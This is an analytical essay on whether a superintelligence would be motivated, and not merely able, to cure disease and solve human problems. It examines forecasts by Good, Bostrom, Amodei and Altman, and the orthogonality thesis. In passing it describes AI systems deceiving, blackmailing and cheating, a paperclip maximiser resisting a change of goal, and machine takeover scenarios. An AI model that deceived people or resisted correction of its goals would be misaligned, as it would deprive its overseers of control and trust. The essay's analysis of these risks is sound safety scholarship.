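# Would a superintelligence want to solve human problems? The missing motive in utopian forecasts

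## The question: being able to help and wanting to help

Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or superintelligence, is an AI system that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Nobody has built one. Many people who expect one also expect it to solve most of humanity's large problems, including disease. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, listed the "elimination of aging and disease" among the technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop. His list also includes weapons that could disarm a nuclear power, and fine control over human moods and motives. Which of these abilities the system would use, and for whom, depends on its goals. Bostrom wrote in the same paper that its designers would have to choose those goals.

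The hopeful argument often goes through without this last point:

1. A superintelligence would be far better than any human at medical research.
2. A system that much better at medical research could find cures for most diseases.
3. Therefore it will cure most diseases.

Even if the first two steps are true, they only establish what the system could do, so the conclusion about what it will do does not follow. The argument needs a further premise, roughly that the system will try to cure diseases and keep trying until it succeeds.

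Suppose a gifted chemist could find a new malaria drug within five years if she tried, but medicine bores her. She wishes nobody ill and enjoys her work on pigments for car paint. Her talent alone gives us no reason to expect a malaria drug from her, and if she were ten times as talented, she would make better car paint. To expect the drug, we would need to know something else about her, such as that her employer could move her to another project or that her sister had caught malaria. People take this motive for granted in real medical researchers, and they are usually right to, because researchers have chosen the field, are paid to work in it and have relatives who fall ill. Ability alone does not give someone any of these reasons to help.

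The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) called this mistake the giant cheesecake fallacy, after the argument that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. *Giant cheesecake fallacy*, a wiki page on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate has taken place, gives this example and two more serious ones, with the missing premise in brackets. The first is that an AI could develop medical technologies that save millions of lives (and it would decide to do so), so we should build it. The second is that an AI could overwhelm all human resistance and wipe out humanity (and it would decide to do so), so we should not build it.

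So pessimists also need a premise about motive. Müller (2021) points out in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that the argument from superintelligence to risk has to assume that superintelligence does not imply benevolence. But someone who warns of a danger needs only a serious chance that the motive to help will be absent or too weak, while someone who predicts that the system will cure diseases needs the motive to be there. A forecaster who says flatly that AI will destroy humanity needs a premise as strong as the optimist's.

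### How the premise goes missing

People argue this way in public. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman interview podcast said about the risks of AI. It drew 1,943 conclusions from 493 episodes, and for 76 per cent of them the supporting argument had at least one unstated premise. The paper then grouped the arguments about existential risk by their causal reasoning. Six arguments, from five speakers, reason that humanity faces nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change, that advanced AI can solve such threats and augment human intelligence, and that on balance AI will therefore probably save people from destroying themselves rather than cause their destruction. No step in this reasoning concerns what the AI would be trying to do.

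Six arguments is a small sample, and language models compiled the shared story in condensed form, so it may omit a motive that a speaker offered. Optimists and pessimists also left about the same share of their premises unstated.

Another six of the arguments that Koçak and colleagues collected do deal with motive. These speakers reason that humans seek dominance because natural selection made them that way, whereas people design AI, so it will have no drive to threaten anyone. If they are right, we have a reason to expect that AI won't attack us, but not that it will cure diseases, just as the chemist's lack of any wish to harm malaria patients doesn't mean the chemist will look for a cure.

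A defender of the three-step argument might answer that a tool needs no motive. Microscopes have none, and doctors have cured many diseases with their help. The mention of augmenting human intelligence suggests that some of the podcast guests had something like this in mind. In 2003 Bostrom allowed that systems specialised for a restricted set of problems might be feasible, but he thought a general superintelligence would be able to take the initiative and make its own plans, and was better described as an "autonomous agent". Even if it did remain a tool, the argument would still need the premise that the system would reliably do what its users asked, and that the people controlling it would ask for cures for everyone ahead of the other things they could ask for.

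### What the terms mean

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires superiority across the board, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does not qualify because it was good at only one thing. The scientific community can do what no single scientist can, but it does not qualify either, because it is not integrated enough to count as one intellect and nobody can hold a conversation with it. A single system that outdid the best oncologist, the best mathematician and the best diplomat at their own work would be a candidate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that the gap in intelligence between such a system and people could be like that between people and frogs.

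If "wisdom" in that definition includes wanting good things, then calling a system superintelligent already implies something about its motives, and the conclusion that it will help people follows from the definition. The question would then be whether the very capable systems that companies build will be wise in that sense.

The instrumental sense of *intelligence* avoids the difficulty. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) takes intelligence to be "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", whatever the ends. Skill at finding the fastest route through a city is equally useful to an ambulance driver and a bank robber. A critic in the American magazine Reason, in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, objects to a similar definition by Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, who define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world.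 The critic argues that this conflates understanding with acting, and so builds a world-shaping agent into the premise. An economist, for example, can understand markets without directing them. The objection is fair up to a point, since a definition cannot settle how real systems will behave. But it doesn't help the optimist, because a system that understood every disease and did nothing would cure none of them.

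A *final goal* is something a system pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps achieve a final goal. For the chemist, a beautiful blue is a final goal and the grant that pays for her laboratory is an instrumental one. Curing disease could be either. An agent that cures people only because it needs healthy workers will have no reason to continue once it has machines that do the work.

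*Motive* means whatever in a system makes it act towards an outcome, as distinct from its ability to bring the outcome about. It doesn't imply feelings. A chess program has a motive to win in the sense that it picks moves that lead to winning, and saying that an AI system "wants" something can mean no more than this. Rendall and colleagues call it a common misconception that an AI would have to be conscious to be dangerous, since developers can train systems in complex strategic behaviour whether or not the systems experience anything. By the same reasoning, an AI would not have to be conscious to be helpful.

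*Benevolence* is having the good of others as a final goal. A nurse who would look after her patients even if nobody paid or watched her is benevolent. Helpful behaviour can also come from self-interest. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports that the researcher Joshua Fox distinguished the two, calling benevolence "axiomatic" when it belongs to an agent's basic goals and "instrumental" when it comes from the power of others to monitor, punish and reward. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives an example of self-interested help in a model where an ASI that cares only about acquiring goods decides whether to trade with humans or steal from them. Under some conditions it pays them in advance, which leaves them better off even though the ASI places no value on their welfare.

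*Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend or value. If a company wants its assistant to admit ignorance and gets it to do so, it has aligned the assistant in that respect. An aligned system may still do much less good than it could. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans who are aligned with ants, in that they do what the ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts. A disease spreads among the ants. The humans could have stopped it if they had spent some time learning about the world, but they never did.

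The standard example of a capable system with a useless goal is the paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom described in 2003 as a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could cure malaria but would have no reason to unless the cure led to more paperclips, and it would resist any attempt to give it a better goal. According to the orthogonality thesis, such a mind is possible in principle, because a mind could have almost any final goal, however intelligent it was.

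### What a full answer has to supply

A forecaster who claims that a superintelligence will solve human problems, and not only that it could, must first say where the motive would come from. Bostrom listed three grounds for predicting what a superintelligence will want. Its designers may be competent enough to give it the goal they chose. It may inherit its goals from a human being, if engineers make it by copying a particular brain in detail. It may also pursue instrumental goals that are useful to almost any agent, such as staying in existence. Only design or inheritance could give it the good of people as a final goal. Instrumental reasoning could at most show that helping people is useful to it for a time.

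A forecast that a superintelligence will solve humanity's problems must also assume that it wants to help humanity as a whole. Bostrom's example of a friendly goal in 2003 was to serve "humanity or some particular human". A superintelligence devoted to one person would cure that person's illnesses but might do nothing about anyone else's. Rendall and colleagues think that states and leaders are likely to demand AI that serves their own interests, and that the most powerful systems will probably come from states that want more influence abroad.

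It is harder to say how strong the motive must be. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence discusses a hopeful case in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* In this case, an AI comes to care a little that free people get what they want. It has millions or billions of other preferences, and this one receives a millionth or a billionth of all the resources in the universe. A millionth of the chemist's 2,000-hour working year is only about seven seconds, but a millionth might be ample for a system with the resources of many stars. The essay still calls the hope an illusion.

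A superintelligence that cares slightly about people could still give them nothing. Suppose it ranks outcomes by *w* × H + (1 − *w*) × G, where H is how well people fare, G is everything else it wants, and *w*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to people. Suppose also that it has a fixed stock of resources to divide between H and G. If each extra unit spent on H always adds the same amount to it, and the same is true of G, the best plan is to spend everything on whichever term gains more per unit after weighting. When *w* is a millionth, that will almost certainly be G, so people get nothing rather than a millionth of the resources. If returns diminish, so that the first cures take few resources and the last units spent on G add very little, people do get something. A weak motive may therefore be enough where helping takes few resources and doesn't interfere with the system's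 other goals.

When helping humans conflicts with a superintelligence's other goals, a weak motive to help is not enough. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison to a person in charge of a hydroelectric project, who may have nothing against ants but will still drown them if there is an anthill in the region to be flooded. One could add that the project would go ahead even if that person were fond of ants.

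A superintelligence would also have to keep wanting to help, because finding cures, testing them and getting them to everyone would take time even at great speed. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to improve its own source code and to lead to more advanced superintelligence, so the motive would have to survive those changes and pass to the successors. It might, because an agent that loses a goal is less likely to achieve it, which normally gives agents a reason to keep their final goals, whether good or bad. Rendall and colleagues add that designers who succeed in aligning a system have no guarantee that it will stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful systems that are not aligned.

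### Where the motive might come from

Optimists have not been short of suggestions. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay on the same website as the one about small preferences, collects several in order to dispute them, among them that anything truly intelligent would value novelty, and that an AI would value fairness because cheats lose their trading partners. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, sorted the possible routes from intelligence to good behaviour into three: direct instrumental motives, lasting benevolent dispositions, and valuing human welfare for its own sake. A finer division gives six candidate sources, and more than one of them could be at work in the same system:

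- Intelligence itself: a mind that surpasses people at everything else will surpass them in goodness too.
- Moral knowledge: the system will find out what is right, and knowing it will move the system to act.
- Reflection: it will examine its own goals and give up those that are cruel or pointless.
- Self-interest: helping people, or trading with them, will serve whatever other goals it has.
- Obedience: it will do what people tell it to do, and they will tell it to cure diseases.
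- Training: its developers will shape its behaviour until it has the goals they want it to have.

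## What optimistic forecasts say about the system's goals

Optimistic forecasters can explain why a superintelligence would want to help people, explicitly assume that it would and ask what follows, or leave its motive out. In most of the best-known forecasts, the motive is an explicit assumption, often made in a subordinate clause or a parenthesis. Few people explain where the motive would come from, though Elon Musk has suggested that a curious AI would want to keep humanity around, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has proposed giving AI something like a maternal instinct.

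### The condition on the last invention

The forecast that machines will take over the work of science goes back at least to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine. People would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and would no longer need to work. Good thought this could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing would be to "give them the aim of serving human beings". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early thinking about the dangers of AI, credits Good's report with both the idea of an intelligence explosion and the idea that machines would need human-friendly goals.

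Three years later, Good was more relaxed. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. He wrote that medicine would "make giant strides every month" and attached no condition to that claim. He did attach one in the next sentence, where he wrote that such machines, "properly 'motivated'", could even make useful political and economic suggestions.

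Good also answered the objection that nobody can properly motivate a machine, because machines feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and that machines might turn out to have feelings after all. A missile does have a motive in the thin sense that it steers towards an outcome, but it will steer towards whatever target someone has set, so the example doesn't show how to motivate a machine properly. For that, Good proposed training the machine much as one trains a baby, by demonstration and by positive and negative reinforcement. He also noticed that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. This would give a selfish machine a reason to become more intelligent, but no reason to cure anyone.

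*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The paper is better known for the claim that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". As the documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the machine would have to tell people how to control it; Good did not suppose that they would work this out for themselves. The machine must therefore be docile before anyone knows how to control it, so its docility has to come from some other source, which the proviso leaves unspecified.

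Barrat complains that people who quote the sentence frequently leave out the proviso. The New Statesman (2023) did, ending the quotation at "need ever make", while Connolly, Althaus and Skipper's *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* kept it. Without the proviso, Good's claim about docile machines becomes a claim about all of them. Good himself later became more pessimistic. The New Statesman reports that in a 1998 autobiographical fragment, written in the third person, he suspected that "survival" in his opening claim should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines.

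Bostrom's 2003 paper discusses a superintelligence's ability to solve human problems separately from its motive to do so. Bostrom found it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help to solve. With advanced nanotechnology, he wrote, it "would be capable of eliminating" disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering. In the next paragraph he turned to the risk that its makers would fail to give it "the supergoal of philanthropy". They might build it to serve only themselves, or they might mean well and make a mistake. The mistake could be as obvious as the paperclip maximiser, or harder to spot, such as a goal that produces a world people would now call desirable but that has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing.

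Bostrom left open how the designers should supply the motive, and wrote that the meaning and implementation of friendliness deserved further thought. He thought they would not need to define the goal in full, because they could ask the superintelligence what they had really meant, or how they would judge an outcome after thinking about it for a very long time. This would help designers decide what to ask of a willing system, but it would not help them get one. Like Good's proviso, the suggestion depends on prior goodwill, since a system that doesn't care what they meant has no reason to answer honestly.

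Bostrom still recommended building superintelligence as soon as possible, "with great care", partly because it could protect people from other dangers such as nanotechnology weapons.

### Geniuses who behave like employees

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published one of the most detailed pictures of a good outcome in October 2024. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, describes what could happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives, including the defeat of most diseases and the lifting of billions of people out of poverty. He says at the start that he is sketching the world "if everything goes right". He defines powerful AI by six properties:

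1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and mathematics.
2. It can use everything that a person working at a computer can use, including text, sound, video and the internet.
3. It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and carry them out by itself, "in the way a smart employee would", asking for clarification where necessary.
4. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
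5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work on separate tasks or together, as human colleagues do.

Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". None of the six properties specifies what the system wants. Even "smarter", in the first property, doesn't specify this, because a footnote defines intelligence as a general ability to solve problems, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. That definition is close to the instrumental sense of "intelligence".

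The third property comes nearest to a motive. A smart employee does the work her employer gives her and asks when she isn't sure what he wants. She does this because he pays her and could dismiss her, and perhaps because she believes in the work. Amodei's comparison attributes her behaviour to the AI system, but none of her reasons. The comparison has some basis, since companies build AI systems to carry out their customers' tasks, and the systems usually do. But the definition assumes that the country of geniuses takes instructions, so it can't show whether they would go on doing so.

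Amodei again assumes that the AI is willing to help when he turns to medicine. He pictures it as a "virtual biologist" rather than a tool for analysing data. It would invent methods, run experiments and direct people in the laboratory as a senior scientist directs graduate students. He bases his case for a large speed-up on the history of biology. A small number of discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, drive much of the field's progress, and often the same few people make them. Many came later than they could have. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast.

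This is decent evidence that a shortage of talent holds biology back. But the discoveries in his sample came from people who already had reasons to do research, so the history can't show what happens when ability comes without the motive.

Amodei then lists five factors that would still hold progress back if intelligence were plentiful: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the intrinsic complexity of some problems, constraints from humans, and the laws of physics. The system's own goals are not on the list and come up only under constraints from humans, where he notes that many things cannot be done without breaking laws or harming people. An aligned AI would not want to do such things, he writes, "and if we have an unaligned AI, we're back to talking about risks".

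Amodei's parenthesis makes the whole forecast conditional on alignment. It also divides AI systems into aligned ones, which bring the benefits, and unaligned ones, which belong to a discussion of dangers. A system that broke no laws, harmed nobody and took no interest in medicine, like the chemist who prefers car paint, would fit badly in either group. The introduction encourages the same division. Amodei calls the risks "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future, and he expects powerful market forces to bring about many of the benefits. Market forces do give companies a motive to develop cures, because patients will pay for them. But that motive guides the AI systems only if they do what the companies tell them, so Amodei seems to rely on their obedience.

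Amodei considers one future in which obedience might not be enough. In the long run, he thinks, AI will be so cheap and so good at everything that the present economic system will no longer make sense. One replacement he suggests is a capitalist economy of AI systems that give resources to people according to what the systems think it makes sense to reward. People who no longer contributed anything would have little control over these systems, and whether they ate would depend on why the systems kept giving. Amodei's answer is that the systems' judgement would ultimately derive from human values. He offers this scheme as one of several possibilities, all of which he says could have many problems.

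The essay's closing argument is about human values, though readers could easily take it for an account of the AI's motives. Amodei argues that basic human intuitions about fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy are hard to argue with and build on one another, so that over time they tend to lead to democracy and the rule of law. He illustrates this with a novel by Iain M. Banks, in which a visitor from a cooperative society beats the emperor of a ruthless one at the emperor's own game. He does not conclude that a superintelligence would adopt cooperation too. In his account, the destination is "where humanity was already headed", and AI "simply offers an opportunity to get us there more quickly". If he is right, people in charge of a willing superintelligence would tend to ask it for decent things. A cure for everyone depends on what those people want as well as on what the system wants,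 but the argument is no evidence that the system would be willing.

Fifteen months later, Amodei raised the question of motive himself in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He repeats his definition of powerful AI, with all six properties, and imagines the country of geniuses as 50 million people who appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. He then asks what a national security adviser should worry about. The first worry begins with the question "What are the intentions and goals of this country?" Its inhabitants could be anything from "completely pliant and obedient" to "strange and alien in their motivations". Amodei thinks a competent adviser would probably call the situation the most serious national security threat in a century. In 2024 he had used the same six properties to introduce a forecast that most diseases would be defeated. The definition is compatible with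 both futures because it doesn't specify what the system wants.

Amodei also discusses the view that AI systems cannot turn dangerous because companies will train them to do what people ask. Its proponents point out that nobody worries about a robot vacuum cleaner going on a murderous rampage. Amodei doesn't think training guarantees safety. He writes that AI systems have already engaged in deception, blackmail and cheating, and that training them is "more an art than a science". He also rejects the claim that training inevitably makes AI systems seek power, partly because they seem to take on humanlike personas from the text they learn from. He still thinks the odds of overcoming the risks are good if people act decisively and carefully. The later essay thus treats the obedience of the "smart employee" as a goal that developers might fail to achieve.

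Even then, obedience would not solve every problem. Two of Amodei's other worries assume a country that follows instructions. In one, terrorists use its inhabitants, and in the other, a dictator or a company controls it. Looking back at *Machines of Loving Grace*, he describes a world in which "powerful AI was applied with skill and compassion", where the compassion seems to belong to the people who apply the AI.

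### Alignment as the first item of a plan

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gives alignment a more prominent place in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). He writes that humanity is close to building digital superintelligence and that the gains in quality of life will be enormous. He argues that ideas and energy have long been the fundamental limits on human progress, so with plenty of both, and with good governance, "we can theoretically have anything else". The wording is careful, since "can theoretically" describes an ability, and whether people get these things depends on what the systems do. Altman addresses this near the end, where he proposes first solving the alignment problem and second making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in the hands of any person, company or country.

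Altman defines solving alignment as being able to "robustly guarantee" that AI systems learn and act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". This definition describes a result but gives no method for reaching it. He also leaves part of the result undecided, since he invites the world to start a conversation about "how we define collective alignment".

His one example of misalignment is social media feeds. He writes that their algorithms clearly understand people's short-term preferences and keep them scrolling by exploiting something in the brain that overrides their long-term preferences. If he is right, these systems have learned a good deal about what people want and use it against them. A superintelligence that understood people far better could do the same.

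The most detailed criticism came from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, he summarizes the alignment plan as "Solve Alignment" and asks how Altman proposes to do it, especially if the solution has to survive wide distribution. He also thinks that giving everybody a superintelligence and a lot of freedom in using it conflicts with making every system act towards what people collectively want. Each system would act for its own user, and making it serve the collective goal instead would give users less freedom than Altman promises. Mowshowitz considers the social media feeds already aligned with the companies that run them.

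The forecaster Eli Lifland, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects to that example for a different reason. He says it suggests that the hard part is getting AI systems to serve long-term goals instead of short-term ones, but he is more worried that nobody will be able to align a superintelligence with any goal. Jeffrey Ladish, another commentator, replied that Altman is wildly optimistic but has the right target.

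Altman's defenders can say that a short blog post is no place for a research programme, and Mowshowitz concedes that these questions are not the point of the essay. But Altman also writes that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us" and that most of the path ahead is now lit, even though the essay's plan begins with an unsolved problem. His assurance makes sense for the capabilities of AI systems, where he points to the scientific insights behind OpenAI's models, but he gives no comparable reason for confidence about their goals.

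Mowshowitz makes much the same charge against *Machines of Loving Grace*, saying it hand-waves away the important concerns. This is too harsh, because Amodei says in his opening paragraphs that he is setting the risks aside and explains why.

Altman writes that people have a long-term advantage over AI because they are "hard-wired to care about other people". He means this as reassurance about work, since people will go on wanting things from one another, but it also suggests that he does not expect such care to be built into AI. A system could act on people's wishes without caring about them, but his forecast then depends on systems that take direction. He describes superintelligence as a brain for the world that everyone can use, "limited by good ideas", and he expects people to come up with the ideas.

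Altman also mentions in passing that "the merge happens slowly". If people merged with their machines, the resulting superintelligence would be partly human and start out with some human wants. The futurist Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of merging. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a 2025 philosophy paper, quotes his 2005 prediction that ageing and illness will be reversed, pollution will end, and "world hunger and poverty will be solved". Kurzweil wrote the whole prediction in the passive voice, without saying who will do these things. He could answer that people will, once they have become much more intelligent by merging with machines.

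Mowshowitz doubts that any merger would last. He points to chess, where teams of humans and computers could briefly beat computers alone, until the humans no longer added anything. A human who adds nothing to the play could still decide which game to play, but only as long as the machine deferred to her, and its motive would then be obedience again.

### What a conditional forecast can support

Bostrom's later book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), stipulates a motive openly. Bostrom asks readers to suppose that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth and technology it brings. He then asks what people would live for in a "solved world", where no practical purpose requires human effort. Elsewhere, he words the supposition as developing superintelligence "safely and ethically". Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book, reads the supposition as covering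 the technological, moral and political challenges of advanced AI.

The supposition leaves the system's motive unspecified. Another reviewer, quoted on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, reads Bostrom as imagining an AI that "does exactly what we ask it to do", which would be obedience. A benevolent system that helped without being asked would also fit. The difference matters little in a book about the meaning of life after work, but the book isn't evidence that superintelligence will be helpful.

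A forecast of this kind is reasonable, just as an engineer can work out how much traffic a bridge would carry before anyone knows whether the city will pay for it. Conitzer also sets motive aside in the chapter that contains his ant example. He says in the abstract that he will not focus on whether a superintelligent AI "would actually want to follow these instructions", though he calls the question important, so he clearly does not claim that the AI will be willing. He argues that people would find it difficult to give such a system sensible instructions in the first place.

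A conditional forecast can show how much is at stake. If Amodei is right about the diseases aligned AI could cure, failing to align it would deprive people of those cures, on top of any harm the AI did, which is a reason to spend more on alignment. Amodei had a similar purpose, since he wanted to give people something to fight for as well as something to fear. The forecast can also reveal obstacles that would remain even if the system were perfectly willing to help. Cells take time to grow and clinical trials take years, so a biologist can dispute Amodei's timetable without taking any view on alignment.

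It can't show how likely the good outcome is. Let A stand for the arrival of a superintelligence that wants to help, and C for cures for most diseases. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(C) = P(C | A) × P(A) + P(C | not A) × P(not A).

A forecast that assumes alignment estimates only P(C | A), the chance of cures given that the system wants to help. If this is 90 per cent and the chance of A is 50 per cent, the chance that the system wants to help and cures follow is 45 per cent. If the chance of A is 10 per cent, that figure drops to 9 per cent. A system with other goals might also cure people for its own reasons, which would raise the overall chance of cures, but the forecaster would have to argue for that separately.

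A forecast can also become uninformative if its author builds too much into the condition. Altman defines aligned systems as ones that act towards what people collectively really want. People really want cures, so an aligned superintelligence would, almost by definition, try to find them. If an aligned system is instead one that does what its owner intends, the claim that it would cure most diseases could be false, for example if the owner had no interest in diseases of the poor.

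An optimist might argue that P(A) is high because researchers learn about AI systems by building them and may learn to control them in the same way. It would then be as reasonable to expect a solution to this problem as to many other unsolved engineering problems. This argument at least addresses the right probability, but it is weaker if the solution is supposed to come from the advanced systems themselves, because they would have to be docile enough to provide it.

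The difference between conditional and unconditional forecasts matters most when someone uses a forecast to justify harm in the present. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* discusses proposals to speed up AI development despite its demand for energy and water, on the grounds that superintelligence will later solve the climate crisis. The paper cites a report that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, wants to commit fully to data centres because the world will miss its climate goals anyway. It also cites Altman, who in 2024 listed "fixing the climate" among the things to expect from AI. Under such a proposal, people live with the emissions whatever happens, but the climate is repaired only if a superintelligence arrives in time, is able to repair it and tries to do so.

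The paper begins with ability, arguing that intelligence is not a single scale on which more is always better. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have different abilities that suit their lives, and a machine could be brilliant in ways that are useless for human problems. A machine that was brilliant in every way might solve any problem that has a solution, but nobody knows how to build one, and it might need too much computing power and time to help with climate change. A narrower system that was better than people at the skills these problems require would be more useful, but even that might not be enough. Poverty and climate change are hard to solve partly because so many people and organisations would have to act against their short-term interests. There may be no solution that works, is morally acceptable to everyone and arrives in time.

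The paper then argues that a system would need the freedom to set goals, gather information and make its own plans in order to find solutions that people have missed. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, it claims that greater intelligence requires greater autonomy, and that autonomous beings can choose their own goals, as people do when they override the ones evolution gave them. A system free enough to solve the climate crisis would therefore also be free to adopt goals that are bad for people, and one that started out aligned might not stay that way. If this is correct, the forecasters have a worse problem than a missing premise, because the more able the system was to help, the less anyone could count on it to try, and the lower P(A) would be.

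The argument moves too quickly from instrumental goals to final ones. A system needs freedom to change its instrumental goals to solve hard problems, but it need not be free to change its final goals. A scientist looking for a vaccine adopts and drops dozens of intermediate goals in a year without reconsidering whether she wants the vaccine. In 2003, Bostrom gave a reason to expect a system to keep its final goals while changing its instrumental ones. He wrote that a true friend wants to go on caring about you and would not choose to become someone who wants to hurt you.

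But Bostrom restricted this argument to systems with a clearly identified top goal, and he doubted that humans have one. Dennett's comparison with people is therefore still somewhat persuasive for AI systems whose goals are as disorganized as ours. The paper's doubts about ability are less convincing now, since they rest partly on studies of the weaknesses of AI systems from 2024 and earlier.

The following table lists what the main forecasts contain about the system's motive, and where.

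| Text | What it contains about motive | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | Stated as a requirement: people must give machines the aim of serving them | Directly after the prediction of an explosion |
| Good, 1962 | Stated in part: "properly 'motivated'" machines, with training like a baby's | The condition is on political advice and not on medicine |
| Good, 1965 | Stipulated: the machine must be docile | Second half of the "last invention" sentence |
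| Bostrom, 2003 | Stated: the designers must supply it | Abstract and the section on initial motivations |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Omitted | The prediction about illness, pollution and poverty |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Stipulated: alignment assumed, willingness implied by the "smart employee" | A parenthesis on human constraints; the third property |
| Bostrom, *Deep Utopia*, 2024 | Stipulated: safe development and good governance | The supposition that sets up the book |
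| Altman, June 2025 | Stated as a task, with a result and no method | First item of the plan near the end |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Raised as an open question | First of five worries about the "country of geniuses" |

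## The orthogonality thesis: whether any intelligence can serve any goal

The orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent system could be devoted to almost any goal. Bostrom, who named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, wrote, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." If this is right, forecasters can't safely leave out the motive, because a mind could surpass people in every ability without wanting to cure diseases.

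Orthogonal lines meet at right angles, like the two axes of a graph. Bostrom imagines a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, on which each point stands for an agent that could exist. An agent of low or high intelligence could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding ways to achieve goals, a definition some of his critics dispute.

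He qualifies the thesis in three ways. A very unintelligent system may be unable to have very complex goals, because such goals take up a lot of memory. To have a goal, an agent must also use it to guide its decisions rather than just store a description of it, and this takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. Finally, some goals don't last in a mind that can modify itself. For example, an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

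*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) points out that Bostrom at first called these constraints "weak" and later dropped the word. The essay still objects that they rule out an indefinitely large number of pairings of minds and goals. This is numerically correct, since a memory of *n* bits can hold at most 2ⁿ different descriptions of goals, and there are infinitely many goals to describe. But this limit matters most for simple minds with complicated goals. Storing the goal of calculating pi takes very little memory, and a superintelligence would have plenty.

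### Belief and desire

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry, but may leave it at home if she likes getting wet. If Hume is right, a system could learn everything there is to know about malaria and have no inclination to do anything about it. His view answers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would come to believe, for example, that disease is terrible, and that this belief would move it to act. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a long reference article, quotes Hume's remark that preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason.

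Philosophers still argue about Hume's view, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. He describes three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves.

Bostrom suggests three ways the orthogonality thesis could hold even if some beliefs motivate any mind that has them. First, a stronger desire could outweigh that motive. If believing that patients are suffering gives any mind some motive to help, a system with an overriding desire for digits of pi would have that motive too, but would go on calculating. Second, a system might become extremely intelligent without ever forming such beliefs. It could predict how a drug affects a parasite, and how a sick person will behave, without forming any view on whether sickness is bad. Third, engineers might build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs or desires. A theory of how beliefs motivate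 would not apply to such a system, but it might still be very good at steering the world towards some outcome.

Bostrom doesn't prove that any of these systems could exist, but an opponent would have to rule out all of them by showing that every possible superintelligence forms the motivating beliefs and that these beliefs always override its other motives. Some moral realists, who think moral claims can be true regardless of what anyone wants, do hold that anyone who fully grasped such a truth would be motivated by it.

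### A planner with two goals

A simple planner makes it easier to see how intelligence and goals can come apart. It has a predictor, which works out what each available plan would lead to, and a scoring rule, which ranks the results. The planner carries out whichever plan scores highest. Suppose it can use a large computing centre in two ways:

| | Patients cured | Digits of pi calculated |
|---|---|---|
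| Plan A | 1,000 | 1 trillion |
| Plan B | 0 | 5 trillion |

The planner chooses plan A if the scoring rule counts cured patients, and plan B if an engineer replaces that rule with one that counts digits. She doesn't change the predictor, so the planner loses no medical knowledge. It still predicts that plan A would cure 1,000 patients, but the prediction no longer affects its choice.

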